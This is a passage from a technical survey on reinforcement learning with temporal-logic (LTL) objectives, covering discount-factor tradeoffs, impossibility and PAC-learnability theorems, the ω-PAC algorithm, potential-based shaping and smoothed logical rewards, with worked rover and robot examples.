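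How close it gets for a particular γ depends on how long the system takes between visits. Take a policy that starts at an accepting state and returns every 50 steps for ever, so that its satisfaction probability is 1. Its return V is the first reward plus the discounted value of being back at the start 50 steps later:

V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁴⁹ V, and therefore V = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁴⁹).

The table compares this careful policy with a hasty one that returns every ten steps but has a 5% chance of falling into the trap on each tour, so its satisfaction probability is 0. The last column shows how many tours Q-learning needs to bring its estimate for the careful policy within 10% of the final value, starting from zero with a step size of 1.

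| γ_B | γ | Reward per visit | Return, careful policy | Return, hasty policy | Tours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.46 | about 200 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 | about 7,500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.17 | about 10,700 |

With the first settings, the return is far from the true probability and ranks the two policies in the wrong order. With the third settings, the return for the careful policy is 0.95, which is close to the true probability. The return for this policy is roughly 1/(1 + 49(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)), so 1 − γ must be much smaller than 1 − γ_B, which must itself be small.

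The accurate settings make learning slow. The simplest form of Q-learning carries a reward back by one state per tour, so the reward's effect takes 49 tours to travel around the loop. Under the first settings, four of these 49-tour rounds are enough because later rewards hardly count. Under the third, learning takes 219 rounds because each adds at most 0.01 to an estimate that has to reach 0.95.

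The learner also has less incentive to avoid delay. One wasted step lowers the careful policy's value by about 0.002 under the first settings and 0.00001 under the third, a difference so small that a neural network's approximation error can easily hide it. Hasanbeig and colleagues similarly object that the scheme can make rewards sparse and small, which may harm convergence. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin say that sparse logical rewards make learning extremely difficult, and their 2025 method is designed to speed it up.

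### Why no fixed discount is always enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward can avoid this problem for every system, even for a requirement as simple as "eventually reach the goal". They consider translations that may use the states, the actions and the formula, but not the transition probabilities, since a learner does not know these. For any such translation into a discounted reward machine, there are transition probabilities for which the policy with the highest reward does not have the highest satisfaction probability.

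The proof uses a choice between two routes. The shortcut usually reaches the goal at once but sometimes leaves the learner permanently stuck, while the slow route always gets there eventually. Suppose the shortcut works 99% of the time and the slow route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving at each step. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.99, the shortcut has a value of 0.99 and the slow route about 0.01, so the learner takes the shortcut even though the slow route has a satisfaction probability of 1. The learner prefers the slow route only if γ is above about 0.999999, and if that route were ten times slower, γ would have to be even closer to 1.

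The general proof covers every reward, including those that depend on the whole history. Suppose that the shortcut always works and the slow route never arrives. The shortcut's expected reward must then be higher by some amount ε, or the reward would already rank the wrong route first. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than ε/2. Now suppose the slow route has a tiny chance of arriving at each step, so small that the system will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The slow route is now certain to succeed eventually, but its expected reward has hardly changed. If the shortcut also fails very occasionally, it is no longer the best route but still has the higher expected reward.

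This does not contradict the theorem about Bozkurt's scheme. For any given finite MDP, a high enough γ makes the best policy for the reward also the best for the formula. But how high γ must be depends on the transition probabilities, so an engineer who doesn't know them cannot be sure that a chosen value is high enough. Alur and colleagues say that a common practice with a closely related scheme is to pick a large default.

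The impossibility proof applies when the translation leaves the MDP unchanged. Combining the MDP with an automaton changes it, and Alur and colleagues left open whether such a construction could preserve the best policy without knowledge of the probabilities. They did prove a limit for constructions that take at most one step of the original system at a time. No such construction can turn every safety requirement into a discounted reward and also ensure that policies with nearly the highest reward have nearly the highest probability of satisfying the requirement. This limit matters in practice because training usually stops at a nearly optimal policy.

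### Average rewards

Discounting makes late events count for less. Maximising the long-run average reward per step avoids this problem. For "eventually reach the goal", Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first arrival. A run that reaches the goal averages 1, however late it arrives, and a run that never does averages 0. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the requirement, which is 1 for the slow route and 0.99 for the shortcut.

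Repeated tasks are harder to turn into a reward, because the policy with the highest average reward may not be the one most likely to satisfy the requirement. Suppose a rover earns a reward of 1 for each completed tour. A rover that is certain to complete a tour every 50 steps averages 0.02 per step. A rover that has a 0.5 chance of getting trapped at the start, and otherwise completes a tour every ten steps, averages 0.05. The second rover has the higher average, although it satisfies the requirement with probability 0.5 rather than 1. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only which basic statements are true can solve this problem for all systems.

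*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) solves this with a machine that also reads the states and actions and records every transition that has occurred so far. From this record, the machine identifies loops that appear to satisfy the requirement, with one prescribed action in each state. It gives a reward of 1 for every step in such a loop, however long the loop is. If the system departs from the prescribed action, the rewards stop until a new transition occurs. Tours of 10 and 50 steps therefore both receive a reward of 1 per step once the rover has settled into them, and the average reward depends only on the chance that it settles into a satisfying loop.

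The proof first shows that no policy has an average reward above its satisfaction probability. It then shows that for every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability, and a policy within 0.01 of the highest average reward is also within 0.01 of the highest satisfaction probability. Discounted rewards cannot guarantee this in general.

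The memory is essential. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives around at home for ever, just as a car that has never been to the station might. A reward that depends only on the current move therefore gives both cars the same long-run average, even if the engineer knows all the transition probabilities.

The machine can be very large because it has to record which transitions have occurred. The rover has 48 combined states, four actions and up to three outcomes per action, so there are up to 576 transitions and up to 2⁵⁷⁶ (about 10¹⁷³) possible records. A single run produces only a few of these records, but a learner that treats each one as a separate state has to relearn what to do whenever the record changes. If the engineer knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough,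 even if the transition probabilities are unknown.

The average reward also takes a long time to learn. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². Because the sum of 1/k² over all rounds is finite, only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round onwards every successful round gives an optimal policy. This was the first proof that a learner can find optimal policies for LTL in the limit without knowing the probabilities in advance. But the algorithm does not indicate when it has reached that round, and the discount factor does not reach 0.99999 until round 100,000. The proof also assumes a finite system whose state the learner can observe completely. The paper gives no bound on training time because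 earlier theorems rule one out in general.

### Discounting the requirement itself

Researchers have also proposed discounted versions of temporal logic, in which the requirement itself gives less weight to later events. Reaching the goal at step n might then score γⁿ instead of 1. In the choice between two routes, the shortcut would now be correct, because a very late arrival scores almost as low as a failure. The reward matches the requirement, so the learner no longer needs an unknown, very high discount factor to find the right policy.

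For a delivery robot, this may be closer to what the engineer wants than plain "eventually". It works less well for safety requirements. Suppose the score for "never enter the trap" drops by γⁿ when the robot falls in at step n. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.00004. A controller that acts ten times a second reaches that step in under two minutes, so a vehicle could crash two minutes into every journey and still score almost perfectly. Raising γ to 0.99999 means a crash isn't discounted this heavily until about 28 hours in, but it also makes learning slow again.

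## Theorems on what a learner can guarantee from finite experience

Even if the reward matched the formula exactly, the rover could try each action only a limited number of times before training stopped, so it might never see some possible results. Yang and colleagues worked out which LTL requirements a learner can still give a guarantee for.

These theorems use the standard kind of guarantee in learning theory, called probably approximately correct (PAC). An engineer chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. This must hold in every finite Markov decision process (MDP). The number of samples (observed transitions) may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, not on the transition probabilities, because nobody knows those before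 training.

An LTL requirement is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a finite horizon. For example, "stay out of the trap for the next thousand steps" is PAC-learnable, but "never enter the trap", "eventually reach B" and the rover's repeated tour are not.

### Two worlds that look alike

The proof centers on two very small environments. In each, a rover starts in a cell and can try to go left or right, but usually its wheels spin and it stays where it is. In world 1, going left takes it to a goal with probability p, and going right takes it to a trap with probability p. World 2 swaps the goal and the trap. The rover cannot leave the goal or the trap once it gets there, and the requirement is "eventually reach the goal".

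Always going left satisfies the requirement with probability 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2. More generally, any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, because the rover eventually leaves the starting cell with probability 1, the timing is the same in both worlds, and the move that takes it out leads to the goal in exactly one of them. So if ε is below one half, no policy is within ε of the best in both worlds.

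Now suppose that the rover never left the starting cell in N samples. This record is equally likely in both worlds, so it gives the learner no clue which one it is in. Whatever policy it picks will be bad in one of them, and in the less favourable world its chance of having picked well is at most one half. The chance of such a record is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner therefore fails in that world with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ, which the guarantee requires to be no more than δ. Solving for N gives

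N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 samples if p is 10⁻³ and 2.3 billion if p is 10⁻⁹. At ten steps a second, the first takes under four minutes and the second more than seven years.

The bound is similar to the 3/n rule for testing, since both depend on the chance that a rare event is never observed. But a tester knows which failure rate to rule out and can choose the number of tests to match, while the learner does not know p, so any number of samples fixed in advance could be too few. If p = 10⁻⁹, the probability that the rover has left the starting cell after a million samples is 0.1%, so no learner can guarantee a correct choice with probability above 50.05%.

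A transition this rare hardly matters if the requirement has a deadline. The rover would need a billion steps on average to reach the goal, so within a thousand steps it has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of getting there, and left and right are almost equally good. In general, a transition of probability p can change the satisfaction probability over H steps by at most about Hp. Finite-horizon requirements are learnable because transitions too rare to appear in a large enough sample are also too rare to matter. "Eventually" has no deadline, so a transition can matter however rare it is.

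Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every infinite-horizon formula. Each such formula has a pattern of behaviour that would determine whether the formula is satisfied if it continued forever, but the opposite outcome remains possible after any number of repetitions. For the rover, the pattern is touring the stations, which satisfies the formula if it never ends, but the rover can still fall into the trap after any number of tours. The proof builds two worlds in which the rover repeats this pattern until a rare transition either commits it to the pattern for good or leads to the opposite outcome. The same lower bound then applies, even to a learner with a simulator that can start from any state.

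Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements, also using two similar systems. Suppose a rover can stay on one ledge or move permanently to another, and must never fall. One ledge is firm, and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving way at each step. Swapping the ledges changes no transition probability by more than one in a billion, but if the rover stays put, its probability of never falling drops from 1 to 0. A discounted reward is much less sensitive to the swap. If the rover earns 1 for every step on a ledge and γ = 0.99, the total falls from 100 to about 99.99999.

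Neither theorem rules out learning in the limit, and an algorithm exists that eventually finds optimal policies for LTL. The theorems also concern the worst environment of a given size, so a learner may well find an excellent policy for a particular machine. But for an infinite-horizon requirement, training data alone cannot guarantee that it has found one.

### Does the effect appear in practice?

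Yang and colleagues tested 15 existing algorithms, each combining one of five ways of turning a formula into a reward with one of three learning methods. In one test, they used a look-alike world with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They ran each setting many times and counted how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best.

For every p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but it took more samples when p was smaller, as the lower bound predicts. Under this bound, a learner that has to succeed in both worlds 90% of the time needs at least 16 samples at p = 0.1 and at least about 1,600 at p = 0.001. Results were similar in a grid world where each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, although some algorithms needed more than 90,000 samples.

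These experiments show that ordinary algorithms slow down at quite moderate values of p, well before the extreme cases in the proof. They do not test the theorem, which needs no empirical support. An engineer who does not know p cannot tell from a training run whether the learner has had enough samples.

### What an engineer can assume instead

The theorem leaves several ways to obtain a guarantee. Each either adds an assumption about the system or promises less.

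**A finite horizon.** The engineer can replace "never" with "not in the next H steps". Yang and colleagues reduce this case to an existing algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the rover's 25 cells and four actions, a horizon of a thousand steps and ε = 0.05, that is about 5 × 10¹⁶. The automaton for the formula multiplies the number of states, in the worst case by a factor doubly exponential in the formula's length. This is an upper bound, and a learner may need far fewer samples, but it shows that a learnable requirement can still be impractical to learn with a guarantee. The result also does not cover step H + 1.

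If a learner knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, it can eventually rule out the ones it has not seen. On the rover's grid p_min is 0.05, so an action that has not caused a particular slip in 59 tries probably cannot cause it, with a 5% risk of error. If p_min were 10⁻⁹, this would take 3 billion tries. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that one algorithm based directly on p_min needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples. On a real machine, p_min would also have to be no larger than the probability of the rarest relevant fault, which is hard to establish by testing.

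Sometimes an engineer knows the transition structure, meaning which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. In the look-alike worlds, this list of transitions alone would show which action leads to the goal. In general, the learner still has to estimate the probabilities. It can keep a lower and an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability and stop when they are close enough, though nobody can say beforehand how long this will take. The guarantee fails if the engineer leaves out a transition that matters, such as a rare sensor fault.

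A second theorem, from *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), covers objectives that give every run a score. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. This means the score depends mostly on the near future. Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. LTL formulas with infinite horizons are not uniformly continuous, because two runs can agree for a million steps before one falls into the trap and scores 0 while the other scores 1.

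Discounted rewards are continuous, including those from reward machines and from Bozkurt's scheme with fixed discount factors. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, everything after step 917 adds less than 0.01 to the total, so the horizon H is 917 steps. But the guarantee then concerns the discounted reward, which matches the formula only if γ is high enough, and a higher γ means a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99999, H is about 1.6 million steps, and a sample bound that grows with H⁴ is about ten trillion times larger than at γ = 0.99.

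A learner can also work for a set time and report the ε it has reached, rather than fixing ε in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that this ε may be 1, which gives no guarantee about the policy.

### Guessing the smallest probability

An engineer who does not know p_min can let the learner guess it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that does this in stages, for requirements of the form "eventually reach the goal". In stage k, the learner assumes that p_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for an ε and δ of 1/2ᵏ. The guess is correct from some stage onwards, and each of those stages has a PAC guarantee. For the rover's p_min of 0.05, the guess is first correct at stage 5, and for 10⁻⁹ at stage 30.

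With probability 1, the learner produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any of these policies within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, as in the average-reward algorithm, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

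But the learner never detects that it has reached that stage. Palasamudram and colleagues derive a lower bound on the gap, which an engineer could in principle use to decide when to stop, but the bound is extremely small. For a task like the rover's, with 48 combined states, four actions and probabilities that are multiples of 1/20, it is about 10⁻⁶⁴⁴, and ε does not fall below that until stage 2,140.

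In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. On nine standard benchmarks, the learned policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case, when the learner still assumed that no transition had a probability below one quarter. This is encouraging, but the proof gives no guarantee for a policy found that early unless p_min is at least one quarter.

### The ω-PAC algorithm on a small grid

Another way to exclude the look-alike worlds is to assume that the system soon shows its long-run behaviour. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) measures how soon with the recurrence time. The ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps in which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states that it will keep revisiting and visits each of them twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies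 that choose one fixed action in each state.

In the look-alike worlds, a small p makes T large. With p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.05, the rover needs about 3 billion steps to have a 95% chance of leaving the starting cell. An engineer who knows that T is 19 can therefore rule out such worlds.

The algorithm, called ω-PAC, counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state. A state-action pair with at least k samples counts as known, and the learner uses the observed frequencies for it. It treats every other pair as if it led straight to success. The learner then repeats three steps:

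1. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model.
2. It runs the policy for T steps from the start.
3. It adds the new observations to the model.

The policy tends to explore unknown pairs because they look attractive. The learner stops when its policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The number k has to be large because small errors accumulate. If N is the number of states, an error of ε/(NT) in each transition probability can add up to ε over T steps. Another 2ε comes from runs that have not settled within T steps. The model can therefore misjudge any policy by up to 3ε. It may underrate the best policy by that much and overrate another by the same amount, so the chosen policy can be up to 6ε worse than the best. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of samples per pair:

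k = ln(2N|A|/δ) / (2(ε/(NT))²).

Perez and colleagues tried the algorithm on a smaller version of the rover's task, with two cells to visit repeatedly and a trap to avoid. The robot's four actions are diagonal. "North-east", for example, moves it north with probability 0.4, east with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves it in place. Together with the automaton, the grid has 12 states. T is 19, and they chose ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10. The permitted error in each transition probability is then 0.05/(12 × 19), or about 0.0002, and k is about 71 million. The 48 state-action pairs therefore require 3.4 billion samples in total.

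With that many samples, the engineer has 90% confidence that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. If the best policy always succeeds, the learned one might fail in three runs out of ten. To guarantee a policy within 0.01 of the best, ε would have to be thirty times smaller and k at least 900 times larger, which means at least 64 billion samples per pair.

Knowing T is also a strong assumption. Perez and colleagues could calculate it because they had designed the grid. If an engineer knows only the smallest transition probability, which is 0.2 here, they offer the bound

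T ≤ 2N ln(ε/2)/ln(1 − p_minᴺ).

This allows for a run that needs 12 unlikely moves in a row, which has a probability of 0.2¹², or about four in a billion, so the bound on T is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. With this bound, the formula for k would give about 10²⁶ samples per pair.

The algorithm took about 40 minutes on the grid, and Perez and colleagues never saw it return a suboptimal policy. They conclude that the prescribed k may be larger than necessary in practice. In a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, they ran the algorithm 20 times for each of several values of k, and a small k was usually enough. But an engineer who uses a smaller k because it worked on other systems loses the theorem's guarantee and has only experimental evidence about the policy.

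### Three different claims

A sparse reward weakens some guarantees much more than others. It helps to separate three claims that an engineer might make after training.

The first guarantee is that a particular policy meets a finite-horizon requirement with at least a certain probability. Testers can check this by sampling runs of the finished policy, without using the reward. The test is therefore just as reliable when rewards were too rare for the policy to learn anything useful.

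If the recurrence time is known, testers can also use finite runs to estimate the probability that a fixed policy satisfies an infinite-horizon requirement. Perez and colleagues describe a method that records a run of T steps, finds the group of states the run has settled into, and checks whether circulating among them forever would satisfy the formula. On their grid, 600 runs of 19 steps (11,400 steps in total) would be enough to estimate this probability for any fixed policy to within 0.1, with 90% confidence. By comparison, ω-PAC may need 3.4 billion samples to find a policy within 0.3 of the best.

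Finding such a policy is much harder because the second claim, near-optimality, compares it with every other policy, including those the learner has never tried. A rover that has never reached B has no evidence about how often a better policy would get there. Sparse rewards therefore do affect this claim, because they make it less likely that the learner has tried the policies that matter.

Testing can sometimes show that a policy is near-optimal. No satisfaction probability exceeds 1, so a policy that tests show to succeed at least 97% of the time is within 0.03 of the best. A separate proof of near-optimality matters mainly when the measured probability is lower and the engineer wants to know whether more training could help. Whether a controller may go into service usually depends on its success probability rather than on how close it is to optimal, since even the best policy may fail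 too often, for example once in ten runs.

The third claim is that a probability computed from value estimates during learning is accurate. This can be false even when the policy is optimal, because the learner only has to rank the actions correctly to choose the right one. For example, estimates of 0.02 and 0.01 lead to the same choice as true probabilities of 0.95 and 0.5. When rewards are rare, the estimates can stay close to their starting values long after the ranking is right.

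The experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues show how much the second and third claims can differ. On a benchmark about processes that compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on its satisfaction probability only began to converge around stage 16, when ε was 1/65,536. An engineer who stopped at stage 4 would have had an optimal policy but almost no information about its success rate from the bounds. Running the policy a few hundred times would have given a much better estimate.

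Computed probabilities can also be wrong because of how learners decide when to stop sampling. Many methods collect samples, compute a 95% confidence interval, and collect more samples if the interval is too wide. Kueffner and colleagues point out that the 95% applies to an interval computed once, after a number of samples fixed in advance. A learner that checks repeatedly has a new chance of error each time. They prove that, for the usual kinds of interval at a high enough confidence level, a learner that keeps checking forever is certain to compute an interval that excludes the true value. They found that most earlier work on the problem checks repeatedly without correcting for this, which invalidates that work's proofs of correctness.

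A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. The first check might get 3%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34% and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Kueffner and colleagues also use confidence sequences, which are intervals constructed to hold at all times simultaneously. These waste less of the permitted error because they account for successive checks sharing most of their data. Together with other improvements, they reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best tool. The method still assumes that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, or has a lower limit on their probabilities.

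### Distant goals and rare hazards

A training signal can be missing because the goal is far away or because a hazard is rare. The two cases can look similar in theory, since both involve events the learner has not observed, but they require different remedies.

A randomly moving rover seldom gets from A to B, but each move on the way has a probability of at least 0.05. A learner that records transitions can therefore discover all of these moves without reaching B after A. About 160 tries of each action in each of the 25 cells, or 16,000 samples, would reveal every possible slip with 95% confidence. Given the map and the formula, a computer could work out a route to a goal that the rover has never been rewarded for reaching. Q-learning keeps no such map and has to wait for the reward, so the delay is partly a result of the learning method. The delay is also easy to notice, because the reward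 stays at zero.

A rare hazard need not make the reward sparse. The rover that passes directly above the trap on firm ground earns a reward on every tour and will probably make a thousand crossings without a fatal slip, so the training signal contains no sign that its satisfaction probability is 0.

Extra rewards for approaching the next station would help with the distant goal, but they would not make the slip occur more often. An engineer could add a penalty for driving near the trap, which might well produce a safer route. But that penalty would depend on the engineer knowing about the trap, so it would do nothing about a hazard that nobody had thought of.

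## Experiments on training with sparse logical rewards

In practice, a learner often fails because it never earns its first reward, a simpler reason than the ones in the theorems. Of the many remedies researchers have tried, some add rewards along the way or smooth out the original one, while others make better use of each attempt. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs to know how much a remedy speeds up training, and also whether the policy that earns the most reward is still the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

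### Waiting for the first reward

Suppose a robot has to turn the right way at 20 junctions in a row, with two choices at each, and earns a reward only if all 20 turns are correct. A robot that turns at random succeeds in one episode out of 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The chance that a million episodes all fail is

(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.39.

Until the first success, every Q-learning update is zero, so the learner's table is the same as it would be if a wall blocked the last junction and made the task impossible. An engineer who began with even odds would now be 72% sure that the task is impossible, because an impossible task always produces a record with no successes and a possible one produces such a record 39% of the time. With 40 junctions, a learner acting at random needs about a trillion episodes to succeed, so a million failures would barely change the engineer's odds.

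In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) use a program that breaks an LTL formula into subgoals and gives the robot a time limit for reaching each one. If the robot does not reach a subgoal in time, it switches to another that the formula also allows. This helps when there is an alternative, but the time limit does not distinguish a difficult subgoal from an impossible one.

With an intermediate reward after every fifth correct turn, the robot has to guess only five turns at a time, which takes 32 attempts on average. If it remembers the stages it has already learned, it finishes all four after about 128 attempts instead of a million.

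### A bonus that backfires

Intermediate rewards can also produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose an engineer tries to help the rover find station B by adding a bonus of 0.1 for every step it spends in the cell just above B while waiting for B. The rover still earns 1 for each completed tour. Let γ be 0.99, with no slips.

A rover in that cell can push against the outer wall and stay there. It earns 0.1 at every step for ever, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If it moves on to B instead, it earns 1 at once, then the bonus again 15 steps later and another 1 a step after that. The value V of touring is therefore

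V = 1 + 0.1γ¹⁵ + γ¹⁶V, which gives V ≈ 7.3.

The best policy under this reward waits beside B and never enters it, so its satisfaction probability is 0. A bonus of 0.07 would have been harmless on this grid, but not on a larger one where a tour takes 32 steps. The engineer cannot tell which bonuses are safe without knowing much about the best route.

Bozkurt and colleagues warn that heuristic rewards of this kind can speed up learning but compromise the objective if the designer is careless. A learner can also accept penalties for danger in exchange for faster progress. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the conditions a robot must avoid as hard constraints during training. Their method still relies on a learned estimate of which states are safe, so it does not prove that the robot will avoid those conditions.

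### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell published a safer way to add rewards in 1999. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the rover moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next step, which leaves

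γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the order of the policies and the differences between their returns do not change.

For the rover, this removes the incentive to wait. If the cell above B has a potential of 0.1 and all other states have 0, each step spent waiting there reduces the reward by 0.001. Over an unlimited run, these discounted reductions add up to 0.1, the same amount the rover loses by leaving immediately.

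The proof requires the potential to depend only on the state, which may include the automaton's state, and to stay the same between the rover's arrival in a state and its departure. If an episode ends after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) rewards the rover for stopping in a promising place, so the final state needs a potential of zero. In Bozkurt's scheme with two discount factors, the extra reward must use whichever factor applies at that step.

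The argument relies only on summing rewards along a run, so it holds for neural networks as well as tables. But it does not show that training a network will find the best policy. Shaping also does not fix the original reward. If γ is so low that a reckless policy earns a higher return than a careful one, it still does after shaping. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that shaping can distort estimates of the satisfaction probability. To read a return as a probability, the engineer has to add Φ(s₀) back.

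### Making the reward smooth

An ordinary logical reward jumps between 0 and a fixed value and is flat everywhere else, so its slope can't guide a learner. Bozkurt and colleagues smooth this reward instead of adding another one. They use a differentiable simulator, which computes each next state and how that state would change if the action changed slightly. A program can then use the chain rule to work out how each action affects the total reward.

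The method applies to propositions of the form g(s) > 0, where g might be a robot's height above a limit. It replaces true and false with a probability:

h(g(s)) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(s))).

With distances in centimetres, a robot 5 cm inside a region counts as inside with probability 0.993, and a robot 5 cm outside with probability 0.007. The automaton can then be partly in several states at once. If it is in the state where B must be visited next, and the robot is at B with probability 0.3, then 0.3 of the automaton's weight moves to "tour complete" and 0.7 stays in the current state. The reward is (1 − γ_B) times the weight on accepting states, so it changes gradually as the robot approaches B.

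In a parking example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at a constant rate. It may park between 10 and 20 metres ahead or between 30 and 40, but must not drive on the grass between the two areas. Only braking rates from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared satisfy the requirement, because a car that stops in the far area has crossed the grass. For gentler braking, the slope of the return is small, so the return rises only slightly as the braking rate increases. A learner that estimates this slope from random trials can easily adjust the braking rate in the wrong direction. Derivatives from the simulator give a much less noisy estimate.

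The main experiments used four simulated robots. In CartPole, the tip of a pole had to reach two heights in turn. The cart had to stay below 10 metres per second and keep returning to within 10 metres of the centre. Hopper, Cheetah and Ant have one, two and four legs respectively. Each had to keep its body above a critical height, repeatedly return to at least 5 cm above that height, reach a set speed and then stop.

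Two of the learning algorithms, SHAC and AHAC, used the simulator's derivatives. The other two, PPO and SAC, are standard methods that learn from sampled rewards alone. Each algorithm trained five times on each robot, for 100 million steps. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

| Robot | State variables | SHAC and AHAC | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | one run learned nothing useful | no run learned anything useful |
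| Hopper | 10 | above 0.8 within 20 million steps | needed all 100 million steps | one run got stuck |
| Cheetah | 17 | above 0.9 | suboptimal after 100 million steps | got stuck consistently |
| Ant | 37 | near-optimal, quickly | suboptimal | suboptimal |

The methods that used derivatives achieved up to twice the return of the others. The paper describes this as a comparison between differentiable and discrete rewards, but PPO and SAC also trained on the smoothed reward, because switching to the discrete reward made no difference to them. Smoothing therefore helps only if the learner uses the derivatives.

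Two further tests support this explanation. SHAC and AHAC mostly did worse than PPO and SAC when trained on the discrete reward, and found no reasonable policy for Cheetah or Ant. With the formulas simplified to a single goal, such as reaching a speed of half a metre per second, all four algorithms eventually scored above 0.9. So PPO and SAC could control the robots, but struggled with the longer requirements.

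The method also works with reward machines. On two Cheetah tasks, SHAC scored about 15,400 and 21,100 after three million steps, while the best discrete methods in an earlier paper scored about 8,300 and 9,100. This comparison is less controlled because both the learning algorithms and the rewards differed.

### How much error smoothing adds

Bozkurt and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the smoothed and discrete returns. Let p be the probability that the smoothing assigns to a true proposition at some chosen distance from its boundary, and let m be the number of propositions in the formula. The difference is supposed to be less than

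1/(1 + (1 − γ_B)/(1 − p)ᵐ).

For one proposition, a distance of 5 cm and γ_B = 0.99, the bound is 0.40. For γ_B = 0.9999 it is 0.985, which is almost uninformative for a return between 0 and 1. The return approximates the satisfaction probability only when γ_B is close to 1, so the bound is weakest where the discrete reward is most accurate. Bozkurt and colleagues recommend starting with a small γ_B and raising it until training becomes unstable.

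The bound also fails for some discount factors that the scheme allows. Suppose that a robot must visit a region again and again, but stays 5 cm outside it for ever. Its discrete return is 0. Under the smoothed reward, 0.0067 of the automaton's weight is on the accepting state at every step, so the return is

0.0067(1 − γ_B) / [0.0067(1 − γ_B) + 0.9933(1 − γ)].

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, this is 0.87, more than twice the bound, and it approaches 1 as γ does. The bound also shrinks as m grows, because the proof assumes that the worst case is misjudging every proposition at once, when misjudging one is often enough.

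The problem only affects states near a boundary. At 15 cm outside the region, the smoothed return is only 0.0003. Even at 5 cm, it would be about 0.07 over the 1,024-step training horizon used by Bozkurt and colleagues. For a safety requirement, the error makes the robot more cautious. A robot that holds its body 5 cm above the height limit for a thousand steps ends up with 99.9% of the automaton's weight in the failed state, so training pushes it to keep a larger margin.

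Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that, for correctness, the probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some distance, and they rely on the computer's number format for this. They also suggest replacing the smooth curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1, but have not tested this change. With it, the two returns would agree exactly for any run that stays far enough from every boundary.

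### Degrees of satisfaction

A reward can also measure how well a run satisfies a formula. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives every formula a value from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Eventually" takes the highest value so far, and "always" the lowest. A program called a monitor updates these values at each step and gives the result as a reward. For a pole on a cart, "balanced" has a value of 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. If a run breaks a safety requirement, the monitor gives no reward, or a penalty, from then on.

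Adalat and Belardinelli compared this graded monitor with a true-or-false one and with each environment's hand-written reward. The table gives average task completion during training for five of their 12 environments.

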